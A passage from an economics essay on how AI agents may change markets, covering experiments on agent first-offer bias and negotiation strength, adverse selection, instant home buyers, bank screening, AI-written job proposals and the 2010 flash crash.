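In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft to see how such agents behave. Assistant agents represented customers who wanted, for example, a particular Mexican dish from a restaurant with live music. Service agents represented the restaurants, or building contractors in a second version of the market. The market came in two sizes, the larger with 100 customers and 300 businesses. An assistant could search, send messages, receive offers and pay, and was instructed to find everything the customer had asked for at the lowest price. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude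 Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and some smaller open models.

Bansal and colleagues tested whether it mattered which business answered first, and it mattered a great deal for every model. Assistants accepted the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and rarely accepted the third. GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time in some conditions. The reported advantage of answering first is 10 to 30 times, but the least biased case falls below that range. When hiring contractors, GPT-4.1 chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. The order of the search results made little difference to the stronger models.

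If customers' AI assistants take the first offer they receive, businesses would gain more from answering quickly than from improving their products or cutting their prices, and Bansal and colleagues expect an arms race in response speed. Suppose one restaurant offers a meal for $20 after one second and another offers the same meal for $18 after three. The assistant takes the first offer, so the cheaper restaurant loses the sale, and a further price cut would not help it. It has to buy faster software, and then its rival does too, although the customer saves only a few seconds.

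However, the businesses in this test appear to have been identical. An assistant makes no mistake by accepting the first of three equal offers, so the result shows only that assistants favor the earliest offer when offers are equal. The claim that better offers lose because they arrive late is an inference from this result.

Another experiment gives the inference some support. When the researchers raised the number of search results from 3 to 100, customers were worse off with most models. The total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to do minimal reasoning) and 65% with Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a longer list leads assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses, whose poor offers arrive early and get accepted. But most assistants contacted only a small fraction of the businesses on the list, so they may just have contacted the wrong ones.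 A cleaner test would have a cheaper offer arrive a few seconds after a more expensive one.

All these models are now at least a generation old. More recent work has found that coming first still matters, though it measures different things. In *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), models bargained over a price against copies of themselves, and the final price tended to follow the opening proposal. This is anchoring, in which the first number mentioned influences what follows. It was strong in older models and persisted in the newer ones.

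*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) describes anchoring in a larger setting, an auction in which buyers and sellers both post offers. The first offer varied widely between runs, but the other side's opening offers then clustered around it, although the rules did not require this. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an October study of shopping agents, had to correct for "a strong primacy bias", a tendency to favour whatever comes first, before it could measure how marketing phrases influence purchases.

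Any gain from an anchor comes at the other side's expense, so a race to name the first price would be mostly waste. None of these studies shows that current agents turn down better offers because the offers arrive late.

Even if they do, this race differs from the one in stock trading because a customer can change how her own agent behaves, while a market maker cannot change the exchange's rule. If she, or the company that built the agent, tells it to wait ten seconds and compare the offers, the advantage of answering in one second disappears, and she gets the $18 meal. She has good reason to do this if she knows about the problem, so a speed race for her orders would probably not last as long as the one on exchanges has, unless the agent's developer earns money from businesses that want to be first.

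### Buying a better negotiator

Firms can also race to have the better agent. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how much the choice of agent matters by setting up a small book market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and talked for about five minutes with Claude, the company's AI model, about what they liked to read. A Claude agent then negotiated trades for each employee with other people's agents on an open trading floor. Anthropic later re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model made more difference to how well an agent negotiated than the instructions did.

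Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), its predecessor, used money, so its results suggest what a better model is worth. In December 2025, 69 employees in San Francisco let agents buy and sell their belongings. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, it randomly assigned each person's agent to Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest model, or Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect.

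Suppose the stronger model costs an extra dollar per sale. Compared with a sale in which both sides use the weaker model, each side ends up as follows:

| | Buyer keeps the weaker model | Buyer upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller keeps the weaker model** | No change | Seller loses $2.45, buyer gains $1.45 |
| **Seller upgrades** | Seller gains $1.68, buyer loses $2.68 | Seller loses $0.77, buyer loses $1.23 |

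Each side does better by upgrading, whatever the other does. When both upgrade, the price moves by only 23 cents and the two sides together are $2 worse off. The same logic holds for any extra cost below $2.45. This logic assumes that the two effects add together, which they may not.

For second-hand goods, the waste is probably tiny, since a few minutes of haggling likely costs cents. But a buyer's saving of $2.45 is about 12% of the average price. If a stronger agent could shift the price of a $10 million supply contract by even a tenth of that share, or 1.2%, it would be worth $120,000 to either side. Each side would then have reason to pay for the best model available, and to pay again when a better one came out. Nobody has shown that the effect carries over to professional buyers with good information about prices. Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in the conclusion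 that a better one is worth paying for.

In *Agentic Interactions*, a paper from the University of Chicago's business school, people wrote the instructions for their own buying and selling agents. Outcomes varied at least as much as when people negotiate directly, and depended heavily on who wrote the instructions. This may not contradict Anthropic's result, because people differ in many ways besides how friendly or aggressive their instructions are. If the writer matters as much as the model, firms will also compete for good writers, though a better price for one side is still a transfer from the other.

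Some of the spending on better agents is useful, though. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. A deal that would not otherwise have happened makes both sides better off, and people would lose such deals if all agents were weaker. But this comparison comes from the mixed markets, where an Opus agent may have made a deal that a Haiku agent would otherwise have got.

In the book market the agents traded well, and most of the shortfall came from what they did not know about their owners. An agent's ranking of ten books matched its owner's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An agent that asked better questions would find people books they liked more, without making anyone else worse off. Aldridge (2026), in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*, a survey of how trading rules have changed, also argues that the main limit on market design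 has moved from speed towards how much participants can report about what they want.

The race over bargaining may also be uneven because households may not notice when their agents are weaker. In Project Deal, people with weaker agents did worse without noticing. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06, against 4.05 for Opus users, on a scale where 4 is even. A company that buys thousands of items can compare prices and see what a better agent saves, but a household that buys one bicycle cannot. Companies might then upgrade while households do not, which would waste less money but move more of it from households to companies. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, also warn that markets of AI agents could worsen inequality if they develop without any design.

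### When customers want the race

Two online grocers both deliver in three days. One spends money to deliver the next day, the other follows, and both end up with the customers they started with. To the grocers, this looks like the race to lay a faster cable. But customers now get their food two days sooner, a benefit they would lose if both grocers slowed down. If customers value the two days at $4 an order and the faster service costs $3 an order, the race produces a net benefit of $1 an order.

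Cutting delivery further, from a day to an hour, might cost another $5 but be worth only 50 cents to most people. A race can start out useful and become wasteful, as the one in stock trading probably did, so whether it should slow down depends on whether its latest improvement is worth the cost.

Wrong prices can set off both sorts of race. Suppose the wholesale cost of a heater falls by $20 and shops are slow to pass it on. A shop that spots the change and cuts its price takes customers from the others until they follow, and the sooner this happens, the more buyers gain. Fast repricing can also help sellers keep prices up, which is a separate problem. Slower correction has a drawback even in finance, where Aldridge lists delayed price discovery as the downside of batching trades.

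If a shop lists a $900 laptop at $90 by mistake, programs that scan for such errors buy the stock within seconds. This is very close to sniping, since the shop loses what the buyers gain and the money spent on scanning a second faster than rivals produces nothing.

Being early can even be harmful in itself. Alvin Roth's *The Evolution of the Labor Market for Medical Interns and Residents* (1984) describes how American hospitals competed for medical students by making offers a little earlier each year, until by 1944 they were hiring students about two years before graduation. Hiring earlier did not increase the number of students, and it left hospitals knowing less about the ones they hired, so everyone could have gained from waiting.

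Concert tickets meet the test for a wasteful race most clearly. Other goods that people get cheaply by being first should meet it too, such as restaurant tables that resellers book and sell on. In these cases, as in sniping, somebody has posted a price that is too low and cannot or will not change it in time. Where sellers can cut prices to win a customer, speed is only one way of competing, and customers usually get part of the gain. A lasting speed race among shops that serve AI agents is therefore less likely, as long as the agents compare offers. Spending on stronger bargaining agents is wasteful to the extent that it only moves the price, and for now nobody knows how much of the spending does only that.

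## Adverse selection: how an information race can stop trade

A faster connection or a better bargaining agent mostly moves money from one side of a deal to the other, and the deal still goes through. But people who expect to lose can refuse to deal. If enough of them do, society loses those trades as well as whatever the firms spent on the information race.

### A market that stops

In the earlier example, an asset is worth 90 or 110, a share m of traders know which, and the market maker breaks even by selling at 100 + 10m and buying at 100 − 10m. The example assumed that uninformed traders would trade at any price. Suppose instead that trading is worth 3 to each of them, perhaps because they need cash for a bill. Since the asset is worth 100 on average, they will then pay at most 103 to buy it and accept no less than 97 to sell it.

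The uninformed traders stay as long as m is 0.3 or less. At m = 0.31 the market maker would have to ask 103.10, so they all leave and she faces only people who know the value. To avoid losing money to those people, she must ask 110 and bid 90, prices at which they gain nothing. Trade stops without any panic or high-speed computer trading.

The loss is sudden. When 30 of 100 traders are informed (m = 0.3), the 70 uninformed traders get a total benefit of 210 from trading, and the informed traders take all of it, gaining 7 each. If one more trader becomes informed, trade stops, so the remaining 69 lose that benefit and the informed gain nothing. If research costs 6 per trade, as before, it is still profitable at m = 0.3, because the informed gain 7. A trader who knew he would be the 31st would stay out, but firms hire analysts and build software months ahead, without seeing how many rivals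 are doing the same.

Traders willing to pay the higher price may leave too. Suppose 32 of 100 traders are informed, 34 will pay up to 3 above the average, and 34 will pay up to 4.50 above it. The ask starts at 103.20, so the 34 with the lower limit leave. Now 32 of the remaining 66 are informed, so the ask rises to about 104.85 and the other 34 leave as well, even though they would have traded at 103.20. Akerlof's used-car market unravels in the same way.

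Trade can also stop when nobody has learned anything new. If the asset might be worth 80 or 120 instead of 90 or 110, the ask becomes 100 + 20m. When a fifth of traders are informed, trade continues at the original level of uncertainty, with an ask of 102, but stops when uncertainty doubles and the ask reaches 104.

### Why firms buy too much expertise

*Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (Glode, Green and Lowery, 2012) explains why trading firms would acquire enough expertise to endanger their own trading. In its model, two firms bargain directly with each other, as firms do when trading most complex securities. The buyer has an extra reason to want the asset, such as a client waiting for it, and makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. The seller can examine the asset before answering, and his expertise is how often he correctly judges whether its value is high or low.

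Let the asset be worth 90 or 110 to the seller and 4 more than that to the buyer. If the seller can only guess, the buyer offers 100, he accepts, and she keeps the whole gain of 4. Now suppose he judges correctly 60% of the time. When he thinks the value is high, the asset is worth 102 to him on average, and when he thinks it is low, 98. The buyer has two sensible offers:

- She can offer 102, which he always accepts. She keeps 2 and he gets 2.
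- She can offer 98, which he accepts only when he thinks the value is low. She gains 4 half the time, or 2 on average, and he gets nothing.

She is indifferent between the two offers, and the model assumes that she makes the higher one. The seller therefore earns 2 from his ability to check, although he accepts the offer whatever he finds. Glode and colleagues compare this to hiring an expensive divorce lawyer, whose main use is to deter the other side's lawyer.

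If the seller becomes more expert than that, the high offer costs the buyer too much, so she switches to the low one. The table gives her best offer at different levels of his expertise.

| How often the seller is right | Asset worth 90 or 110 | Asset worth 80 or 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100, always accepted | 100, always accepted |
| 55% | 101, always accepted | 102, always accepted |
| 60% | 102, always accepted | 96, accepted half the time |
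| 65% | 97, accepted half the time | 94, accepted half the time |

In general, every deal goes through if the seller's accuracy exceeds 50% by no more than half the gain from trade divided by the gap between the two values. Here that limit is 2/20, or ten percentage points, so a seller would like to be right exactly 60% of the time.

Each firm is the buyer in some deals and the seller in others. If no firm has any expertise, a firm makes 4 when it proposes and nothing when it responds, so it averages 2. If only one firm reaches 60%, it averages 3 and the firms it deals with average 1. So unless expertise is expensive, every firm buys it, and each then averages 2 minus what it paid, which is less than if none had bought any.

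So far the race is only wasteful. But suppose uncertainty jumps, so that the asset may be worth 80 or 120, and firms are right 60% of the time. Buyers then offer 96, sellers refuse half the time, and half of the gains from trade disappear. Firms that had stopped at 55% would still be trading. In normal times, though, a firm earns 2 at 60% whenever it responds to an offer, and only 1 at 55%. In turbulent times it earns nothing at 60% and 2 at 55%. Leaving aside the cost of the extra expertise, a firm still prefers 60% as long as turbulent times make up less than a third of its deals. In Glode and colleagues' own example, which includes the cost, the arms race survives if the chance of a 50% jump in uncertainty is at most about 15%.

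Trade fails more abruptly in the model than it would in reality, because there are only two possible values and every firm buys expertise up to the point where trade would fail. The model also assumes that expertise has no social use. Glode and colleagues accept that it has some in reality, and show that if expertise also earned firms other income, breakdowns would be at least as frequent, because firms would have more reason to buy it.

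As evidence, they point to the collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in 1998 and the mortgage crisis a decade later. In both cases, new strategies or securities rewarded specialists, and then a shock made values much harder to judge. Financial firms also lay off professionals after a crisis, which is strange if uncertainty makes experts more valuable. This fits the model, but other explanations fit too. In 2008, for example, many banks refused to deal because they feared that the other side would go bankrupt.

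AI may undermine the assumption that firms cannot shed expertise quickly. A bank needs months to dismiss fifty analysts but can stop using a rented model in a minute. This would help keep trade going only if the other side could see that the bank had stopped, and it is hard for a bank to prove that it has not looked something up.

### Debt that nobody bothers to check

Some assets trade easily because few people study them. Dang, Gorton and Holmstrom (2020), in *The Information View of Financial Crises*, argue that short-term debt can serve almost as money because its design removes the incentive to acquire private information about it.

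A bond that promises to pay 80 and is backed by an asset worth either 90 or 110 will pay 80 in both cases, so its buyer gains nothing by learning the asset's value. Someone buying the asset itself for 100 would gain 5 on average by learning its value first, because half the time she would avoid a loss of 10. If this information costs 4, only traders buying the asset itself will pay for it.

Then bad news arrives, and everyone learns that the asset is now worth either 70 or 90. The bond will pay 70 or 80, so it is worth 75 on average. Checking before buying saves the buyer from overpaying by 5 half the time, which is worth 2.50 on average. Since checking costs 4, it still isn't worthwhile, and the bond goes on trading at 75. If checking cost only 1, it would be worthwhile, and any seller would have to wonder what the buyer knew.

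*Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises* (2020), by the same three economists, argues that people respond by trading less. In the example, the bond's owner could keep the bond and sell a promise backed by it, of 74 instead of 80. That promise will pay 70 or 74, so it sells for 72, and checking it is worth exactly 1. She raises 72 instead of 75, but no buyer has a reason to investigate. As investigation gets cheaper, the amount she can raise this way falls, down to the 70 that the bond is certain to pay.

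### What cheap investigation might do

These ideas suggest an argument about AI, with four premises:

1. AI makes it much cheaper to investigate an asset.
2. Some assets trade easily only because investigating them costs more than it is worth.
3. Cheaper investigation will make some of those assets worth investigating.
4. People trade less when the other side may have investigated and they have not.

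If all four hold, AI will make some markets that now work smoothly harder to trade in, because traders will fear being outsmarted even on assets that used to be too dull to study.

The first premise is reasonable for information that can be found by reading, such as the contents of the thousands of loan files behind a mortgage bond, but weaker for facts that nobody has written down. The second and third don't apply to every safe asset. A bond that pays 80 in all circumstances is not worth checking even if checking is free, so government bills and insured bank deposits should be unaffected. The risk is to nearly safe assets, such as mortgage bonds after bad news about house prices.

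The fourth premise is the most doubtful, because AI may also inform the weaker side. If checking the bond costs a penny, the buyer and the seller will both check, and the bond will trade at 70 or at 80 without either fearing that the other knows more. An owner who was counting on 75 may get only 70, a loss of insurance that Hirshleifer also described, but she can still sell.

The objection holds only if AI narrows the gap between professionals and ordinary investors. Neither of the earlier studies, on ChatGPT outages and on hedge funds that use generative AI, measures whether it does. One could test this by looking at spreads during outages. If AI mainly protects the uninformed, market makers and small investors should be more exposed without it, and spreads should widen.

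The objection also has a theoretical problem, because two people with equal skill don't necessarily know the same thing. If a buyer and a seller each judge an asset correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they disagree in 48% of cases. Glode and colleagues extend their model to cases where both sides have expertise. With the numbers used above, in one version of the bargaining, trade always goes through only if each side is right no more than about 56.5% of the time. The limit is 60% when only the seller is expert, so giving the buyer the same tools makes trade more fragile in this case.

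This problem goes away if both sides are nearly always right, or if they reach the same answer by using the same model on the same documents. That shared answer may be wrong, which is a separate danger. The problem is therefore probably worst while many firms have fairly good private analysis but reach different conclusions.

### Selling a house to an algorithm

Instant buyers, or iBuyers, are companies that use pricing software to make cash offers on homes within hours, then resell the homes they buy. They are a kind of market maker, and a household selling to one usually knows more about its home than the company can learn from its software.

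Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2020), in *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?*, studied these companies' deals in the years before the pandemic. Instant buyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for comparable homes, a loss of about $9,000 for the average seller, and earned a gross margin of about 5%. Sellers accepted the lower price because an ordinary sale took about 90 days. A home's recorded features, its postcode and the date explained over 80% of the price variation in instant buyers' deals but only 68% in other deals. The difference presumably comes from things that other buyers notice but the software has no data on, such as the view or the state of the house next door.

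Suppose the software values two homes at $300,000 each, when one is worth $285,000 and the other $315,000. Its valuations are right on average, and each is off by only about 5%. After a 3.6% discount, the company offers $289,200 for each home. The owner of the worse home accepts, but the owner of the better one refuses unless she is desperate to move. If she refuses, the company buys only the worse home and loses $4,200 on it. Tomasz Piskorski, one of the study's four economists, wrote for Columbia Business School that an error of just above 5% of a home's value can be enough to make an instant buyer's market share collapse.

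The companies seem to have known this. They bought nothing from the quarter of homes hardest to price, even in cities where they were active. In the economists' simulation, an instant buyer's market share would fall from about 5% to just above 1% if it could not tell good homes from bad ones. Its share would fall below 1% if it took ten days longer to get an equally accurate valuation, because speed is the only thing it sells.

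Zillow, which runs the most visited property website in the United States, tried to grow much faster. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). On 2 November, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close its home-buying business, Zillow Offers, and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written off $304 million, about $31,000 for each home it bought that quarter, because it had paid more for the homes than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

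It is unclear whether this was adverse selection. Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting house prices, and a bad forecast for a whole city can lose money even if no seller knows anything special. Buchak and colleagues don't claim to know why Zillow expanded, but they argue that conditions in 2021 favored adverse selection. Prices were rising in most places, so owning homes should have made money. Homes were also selling unusually fast. In June 2021 the typical home found a buyer within 30 days in about 67% of American metropolitan areas, compared with 5% a year earlier. An owner who can sell in a month has little reason to accept an instant buyer's discounted offer unless the software has overvalued her home. When Buchak and colleagues simulated a market that fast, roughly 80% of the homes that the instant buyer judged to be sound were of low quality.

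The two explanations overlap, because owners are more willing to accept an offer that is too high, whether the software has misjudged the condition of one roof or prices across the whole city. But no public data show how many of Zillow's homes had hidden faults, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The housing market carried on because households could still list their homes in the usual way, but the intermediaries withdrew. Other instant buyers appear to have bought less in late 2021, and Redfin closed its programme in 2022. This breakdown was milder than the one in the market maker example, where uninformed traders had nowhere else to go.

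Instant buyers are also a test of whether AI can help the less informed side of a trade. According to Opendoor's *OPEN Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), the company is building a system in which sellers record video and audio of their homes and AI turns the recordings into a profile of each home's condition, "to avoid adverse selection". It is too early to say whether this works. Opendoor's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $883 million, 43.7% lower than a year earlier, and its operating margin was −16.3%, according to StockStory's *Opendoor (NASDAQ:OPEN) Reports Sales Below Analyst Estimates In Q2 CY2026 Earnings* (2026), but those figures have many possible causes. Even if inspection improves, that may not be enough. Buchak and colleagues estimate that instant buyers with perfect pricing technology would still handle only about 20% of sales, because they have to keep homes empty until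 they resell them.

### Lending against a bank that screens better

A bank with a poor screening system can lose money because it wins customers whom better-informed lenders did not want. Economists call this the winner's curse.

Suppose 100 people each want to borrow 100. Ninety will repay and ten will pay back nothing, and two banks each serve half of both groups. If neither bank can identify the defaulters, each lends 5,000 and is repaid by only 45 borrowers, so it has to charge about 11% interest to break even. Then Bank A buys software that identifies the defaulters. It turns away its five, who go to Bank B. Bank B now lends 5,500 to its original 45 good borrowers and all ten defaulters, and has to charge about 22% to break even.

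Bank A no longer has any defaults to cover, but it only needs to charge a little less than Bank B. If it charges 20%, its own customers pay almost twice the rate they paid before the software arrived. If Bank B's good customers can compare rates, they will move to Bank A, leaving Bank B with ten defaulters and no interest rate that would cover the losses. Bank B then stops lending, and good borrowers can get a loan only from Bank A.

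If Bank B buys the same software, neither bank lends to the defaulters, and competition pushes the rate down towards the banks' other costs. That race benefits people who repay. In *Information Technology and Financial Services Competition* (2003), Robert Hauswald and Robert Marquez similarly distinguished technology that widens one lender's advantage in processing information, which raises interest rates, from technology that spreads information among lenders, which lowers them. AI could do either, depending on whether banks build their own models from private data or buy similar ones.

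Sherrill Shaffer's *The Winner's Curse in Banking* (1998) gives some evidence for the basic effect. New banks, which attract applicants whom established banks have rejected, had higher loan losses for years after opening. Shaffer also noted that a shared filter, such as a credit score that every bank buys, reduces the problem, because an applicant rejected by one bank will also be rejected by the next.

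Rocket, the largest American home lender, has mostly avoided the problem. Piskorski found that Rocket, which offers a quick online application, charged 0.14 to 0.16 percentage points more than traditional banks and still won customers. It specialises in loans that government-sponsored companies guarantee, and quickly sells them on. The guarantee gives investors little reason to study each borrower, much as the holder of a very safe bond has little reason to study the asset behind it. Fast automated lending has therefore grown most where lenders lose little by being outsmarted, so we can't infer much from its success about how it would fare against a better-informed rival.

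### Job applications that anyone can write

Employers also know less than applicants do about the applicants' abilities. Michael Spence argued in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) that applicants can overcome this by doing something that takes effort or money, as long as it takes less for able people than for others. A carefully tailored application used to be a minor signal of this kind. AI now lets anyone produce one with almost no effort, so here the technology reduces the information available instead of giving one side more of it.

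Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied the effect on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs, with budgets of $30 to $250, and 2.7 million applications sent between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site introduced its own tool, which writes a proposal with one click.

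The economists had a language model grade proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how closely each one addressed the particular job. Near-copies of a worker's other applications lost most of their marks. Before ChatGPT, workers took an average of about a minute and a half between opening a job and applying, according to click records.

Workers who spent longer on their proposals tailored them better and were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Employers valued better proposals enough that an improvement of one standard deviation raised a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting her price by $25.67.

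By the spring and summer of 2024 this figure had fallen to $14.85. Proposals written with the site's tool had an average grade of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. But among the tool's proposals, those that workers had spent longer on got lower grades, and a high grade no longer predicted a five-star result. The average job also attracted 63 applications, up from 29. Each worker had good reason to use the tool, but as a result employers had more applications to read and learned less from each.

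To find out who gains and loses, Galdin and Silbert estimated a model of the market from pre-ChatGPT data, then removed the written proposals from it. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and workers from the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to have somewhat higher costs, so they could not make up for the lost signal by lowering their prices. This is a mild form of the used-car problem. Wages fell by 5%, and employers came out very slightly ahead because the lower pay more than made up for the weaker workers. Employers filled only 1.5% fewer jobs, and the total benefit to workers and employers fell by 1%.

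The simulation assumes that proposals reveal nothing, but in the 2024 data employers still paid something for a good one. It also leaves out AI's effect on how well people code. The jobs are small, and few applicants ever wrote more than a paragraph for them. For a job that pays a salary for years, an employer can afford interviews and tests, so losing the cover letter should matter less.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) also used Freelancer.com's data and found that the link between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer weakened by 52% after the site introduced its tool. Employers relied more on workers' past jobs instead, and experienced employers adjusted the most. A work history is hard to fake, but newcomers don't have one, and a good letter used to be one of the few ways they could stand out. Workers who had never won a job on the site sent 13% of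 applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards.

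## Flash crashes

In the adverse selection examples, trade stops because people expect to lose money to someone who knows more. A market can also break down because the firms that normally buy from anyone who wants to sell quickly already hold as much as they are willing to. If people keep selling, the price can then fall a long way before other buyers notice. The result is a flash crash, a very large price move that happens and mostly reverses within minutes.

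The quick reversal distinguishes a flash crash from an ordinary bad day. In late November 2026 the Nasdaq index fell 4.6% and regained part of the loss the same day (International Business Times, *Nasdaq Plunges 4.6% Before Dramatic Rebound*, 2026). This was volatility rather than a flash crash, since traders had news about inflation, tariffs and AI investment to disagree over. Shortly before, the S&P 500 had lost well over 5% in five trading sessions (Kawa, *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026*, 2026), which was too gradual to be a flash crash. When a bubble bursts, buyers decide they had been paying too much, and prices can stay low for years.

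The loss from a single firm's error may stay within the firm, as it largely did when faulty software cost the broker Knight Capital more than $400 million in 2012. But an error can also set off a flash crash. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares and entered an order for $444 billion. The bank sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and Stockholm's main index briefly fell by about 8%. How far prices fall after such a mistake depends on the market's fragility, or how readily a small shock produces a very large change in prices or a halt in trade.

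### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The best-documented flash crash hit American markets on 6 May 2010. The official account, released that September, is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written by staff of the CFTC, which regulates American futures markets, and the SEC, which regulates share trading.

Prices had been falling all day on worries about Greece's debts. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, offers to buy S&P 500 futures were down to less than half their morning level. At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, S&P 500 futures contracts that trade only on the Chicago exchange CME, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The company's program was instructed only to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took about 20 minutes, while one of the same size earlier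 in the year had taken more than five hours.

At first there were enough buyers, including fast trading firms, investors who wanted to own the index, and arbitrageurs. The arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall from Chicago to the stock market.

The fast firms soon began trading contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. The program sold a fixed share of trading volume, so this trading made it sell faster, although hardly anyone new was buying.

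By 2:45:28 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and offers to buy had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of their level at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), the head of CME's parent company, told the Senate that in the last drop several traders sold a total of 1,100 contracts, worth about $58 million, and the price fell 12.75 points, more than 1%, in about half a second. The gap between the best offers to buy and to sell widened from 0.25 points to 6.5 for less than a millisecond.

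The drop triggered a CME safeguard that stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still place, change or withdraw orders, but the exchange executed none until it reopened with an auction like the one that starts each day. The price then stopped falling and soon began to rise. The mutual fund company's program kept selling until about 2:51 and sold more contracts during the recovery than during the fall. The order's size alone therefore cannot explain the crash, which also depended on the shortage of buyers.

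CME Group (2010) credited the pause with giving buyers time to return, and disputed that the futures order had caused the crash. CME runs the market and the safeguard, so it has an interest in both claims, and one event cannot show what would have happened without a pause. The timing is still consistent with its account of the pause, since the last sellers needed half a second and anyone deciding whether to buy probably needed longer.

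Many individual shares kept falling after futures had begun to recover, according to CME Group's own chronology. Firms that post prices for shares often use software that shuts down when prices move unusually, so that a person can check the data, and on 6 May many of these systems shut down together. Some of the remaining offers to buy were placeholders from market makers, who had to quote a price at all times and could bid a penny if they did not want to trade. Accenture, a consulting company whose shares had cost about $40, traded at one cent.

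Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. By 3:08 most prices were nearly back to normal. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, but an investor who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price had to bear the loss.

### How an order book empties

The events of that afternoon suggest a mechanism in six steps:

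1. Sellers arrive much faster than buyers, and some of them will sell at any price.
2. Intermediaries buy the difference until they hold as much as they are willing to.
3. They stop buying, and some sell what they hold or withdraw their offers.
4. The few offers to buy that remain are small and far apart in price.
5. An ordinary order uses up these offers and ends at a price that nobody thinks is right.
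6. Programs react to that price automatically. Some sell and others shut down, which empties the book further.

A small order book shows the later steps. Suppose these are the offers to buy one company's shares, on a normal day and after most firms have withdrawn:

| Price offered | Shares wanted on a normal day | Shares wanted after withdrawals |
|---|---|---|
| $40.00 | 500 | 50 |
| $39.99 | 500 | 50 |
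| $39.90 | 1,000 | 100 |
| $39.00 | 2,000 | 100 |
| $0.01 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

On a normal day, someone who sells 400 shares gets $40 for each, or $16,000. After the withdrawals, the same order uses up the first four offers to buy and sells its last 100 shares for one cent each. The seller gets $11,890.50, and the latest price is one cent. Suppose another investor has left a stop-loss order, a standing instruction to sell 200 shares if the price drops below $36. The broker's software carries it out at once, and she receives $2 for shares that were worth $8,000 a moment earlier.

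If trading had paused before the first sale, and a single buyer had used the pause to offer $39.50 for 500 shares, the 400 shares would have sold for $15,889.50 and the stop-loss order would not have triggered.

In *From latent risk to market collapse*, Haynes (2026) compares flash crashes to accidents in which the holes in several layers of defence line up. The layers he lists are circuit breakers, risk controls on algorithms, liquidity monitoring, regulatory supervision, and human intervention. In 2010 the seller's program had no price limit, and individual shares had no automatic pause. The half-second drop left no time for a person to step in.

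### What the fastest traders did

The CFTC had records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used these records to study more than 15,000 accounts during the crash and the three days before it. No trader in this market has an official duty to post prices, so the economists had to identify the intermediaries by their behaviour.

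"The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market" identifies accounts that bought and sold steadily during the three days before the crash but kept their holdings small, both at the end of each day and from minute to minute. It classifies the 16 busiest as high-frequency traders and the rest as market makers. On an average day in that period, 15 active high-frequency traders accounted for 34% of trading volume and 189 market makers for about 10%.

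The high-frequency traders together never held more than about 4,000 contracts, and the market makers never more than 1,500. While prices fell, longer-term investors as a group sold about 34,000 more contracts than they bought, or some 2,500 a minute. At that rate, the high-frequency traders and market makers would have reached those maximums in under two and a half minutes if no one else had bought. Traders who could sell shares against the futures seem to have bought most of the rest.

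Kirilenko and colleagues then compared, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with the price. Market makers normally bought as the price fell, but during the crash this relationship changed, and they seem to have responded more slowly. Over short periods, high-frequency traders normally bought as the price rose and sold as it fell, and this pattern did not change detectably while the price was falling.

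This result is less reassuring than it sounds. If fast firms behave the same way in a crash as on a quiet day, they still refuse to hold more than a few thousand contracts and still quickly resell what they buy. Shortly before the trading pause, they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts while the price fell further. Selling this quickly does little harm as long as there are other buyers.

The same records contain signs of sniping. On the days before the crash, high-frequency traders did 34% of the buying that accepted posted offers. Their share was 58% in the last 100 contracts before the price rose and only 15% in the first 100 afterwards, so they were buying the last contracts available at the lower price. They did much the same on the day of the crash, which suggests that sniping did not set that day apart.

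Kirilenko and colleagues attribute the crash to a temporary wave of selling too large for intermediaries to absorb. In an early draft, they concluded that high-frequency traders had not triggered the crash but had made prices more volatile. In the published version, they claim only that these traders' pattern of trading did not change during the roughly 13 minutes when prices were falling, which is a short period to draw on. The records cover only completed trades, so they cannot show which firms withdrew their offers.

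### A rival account: broken links between markets

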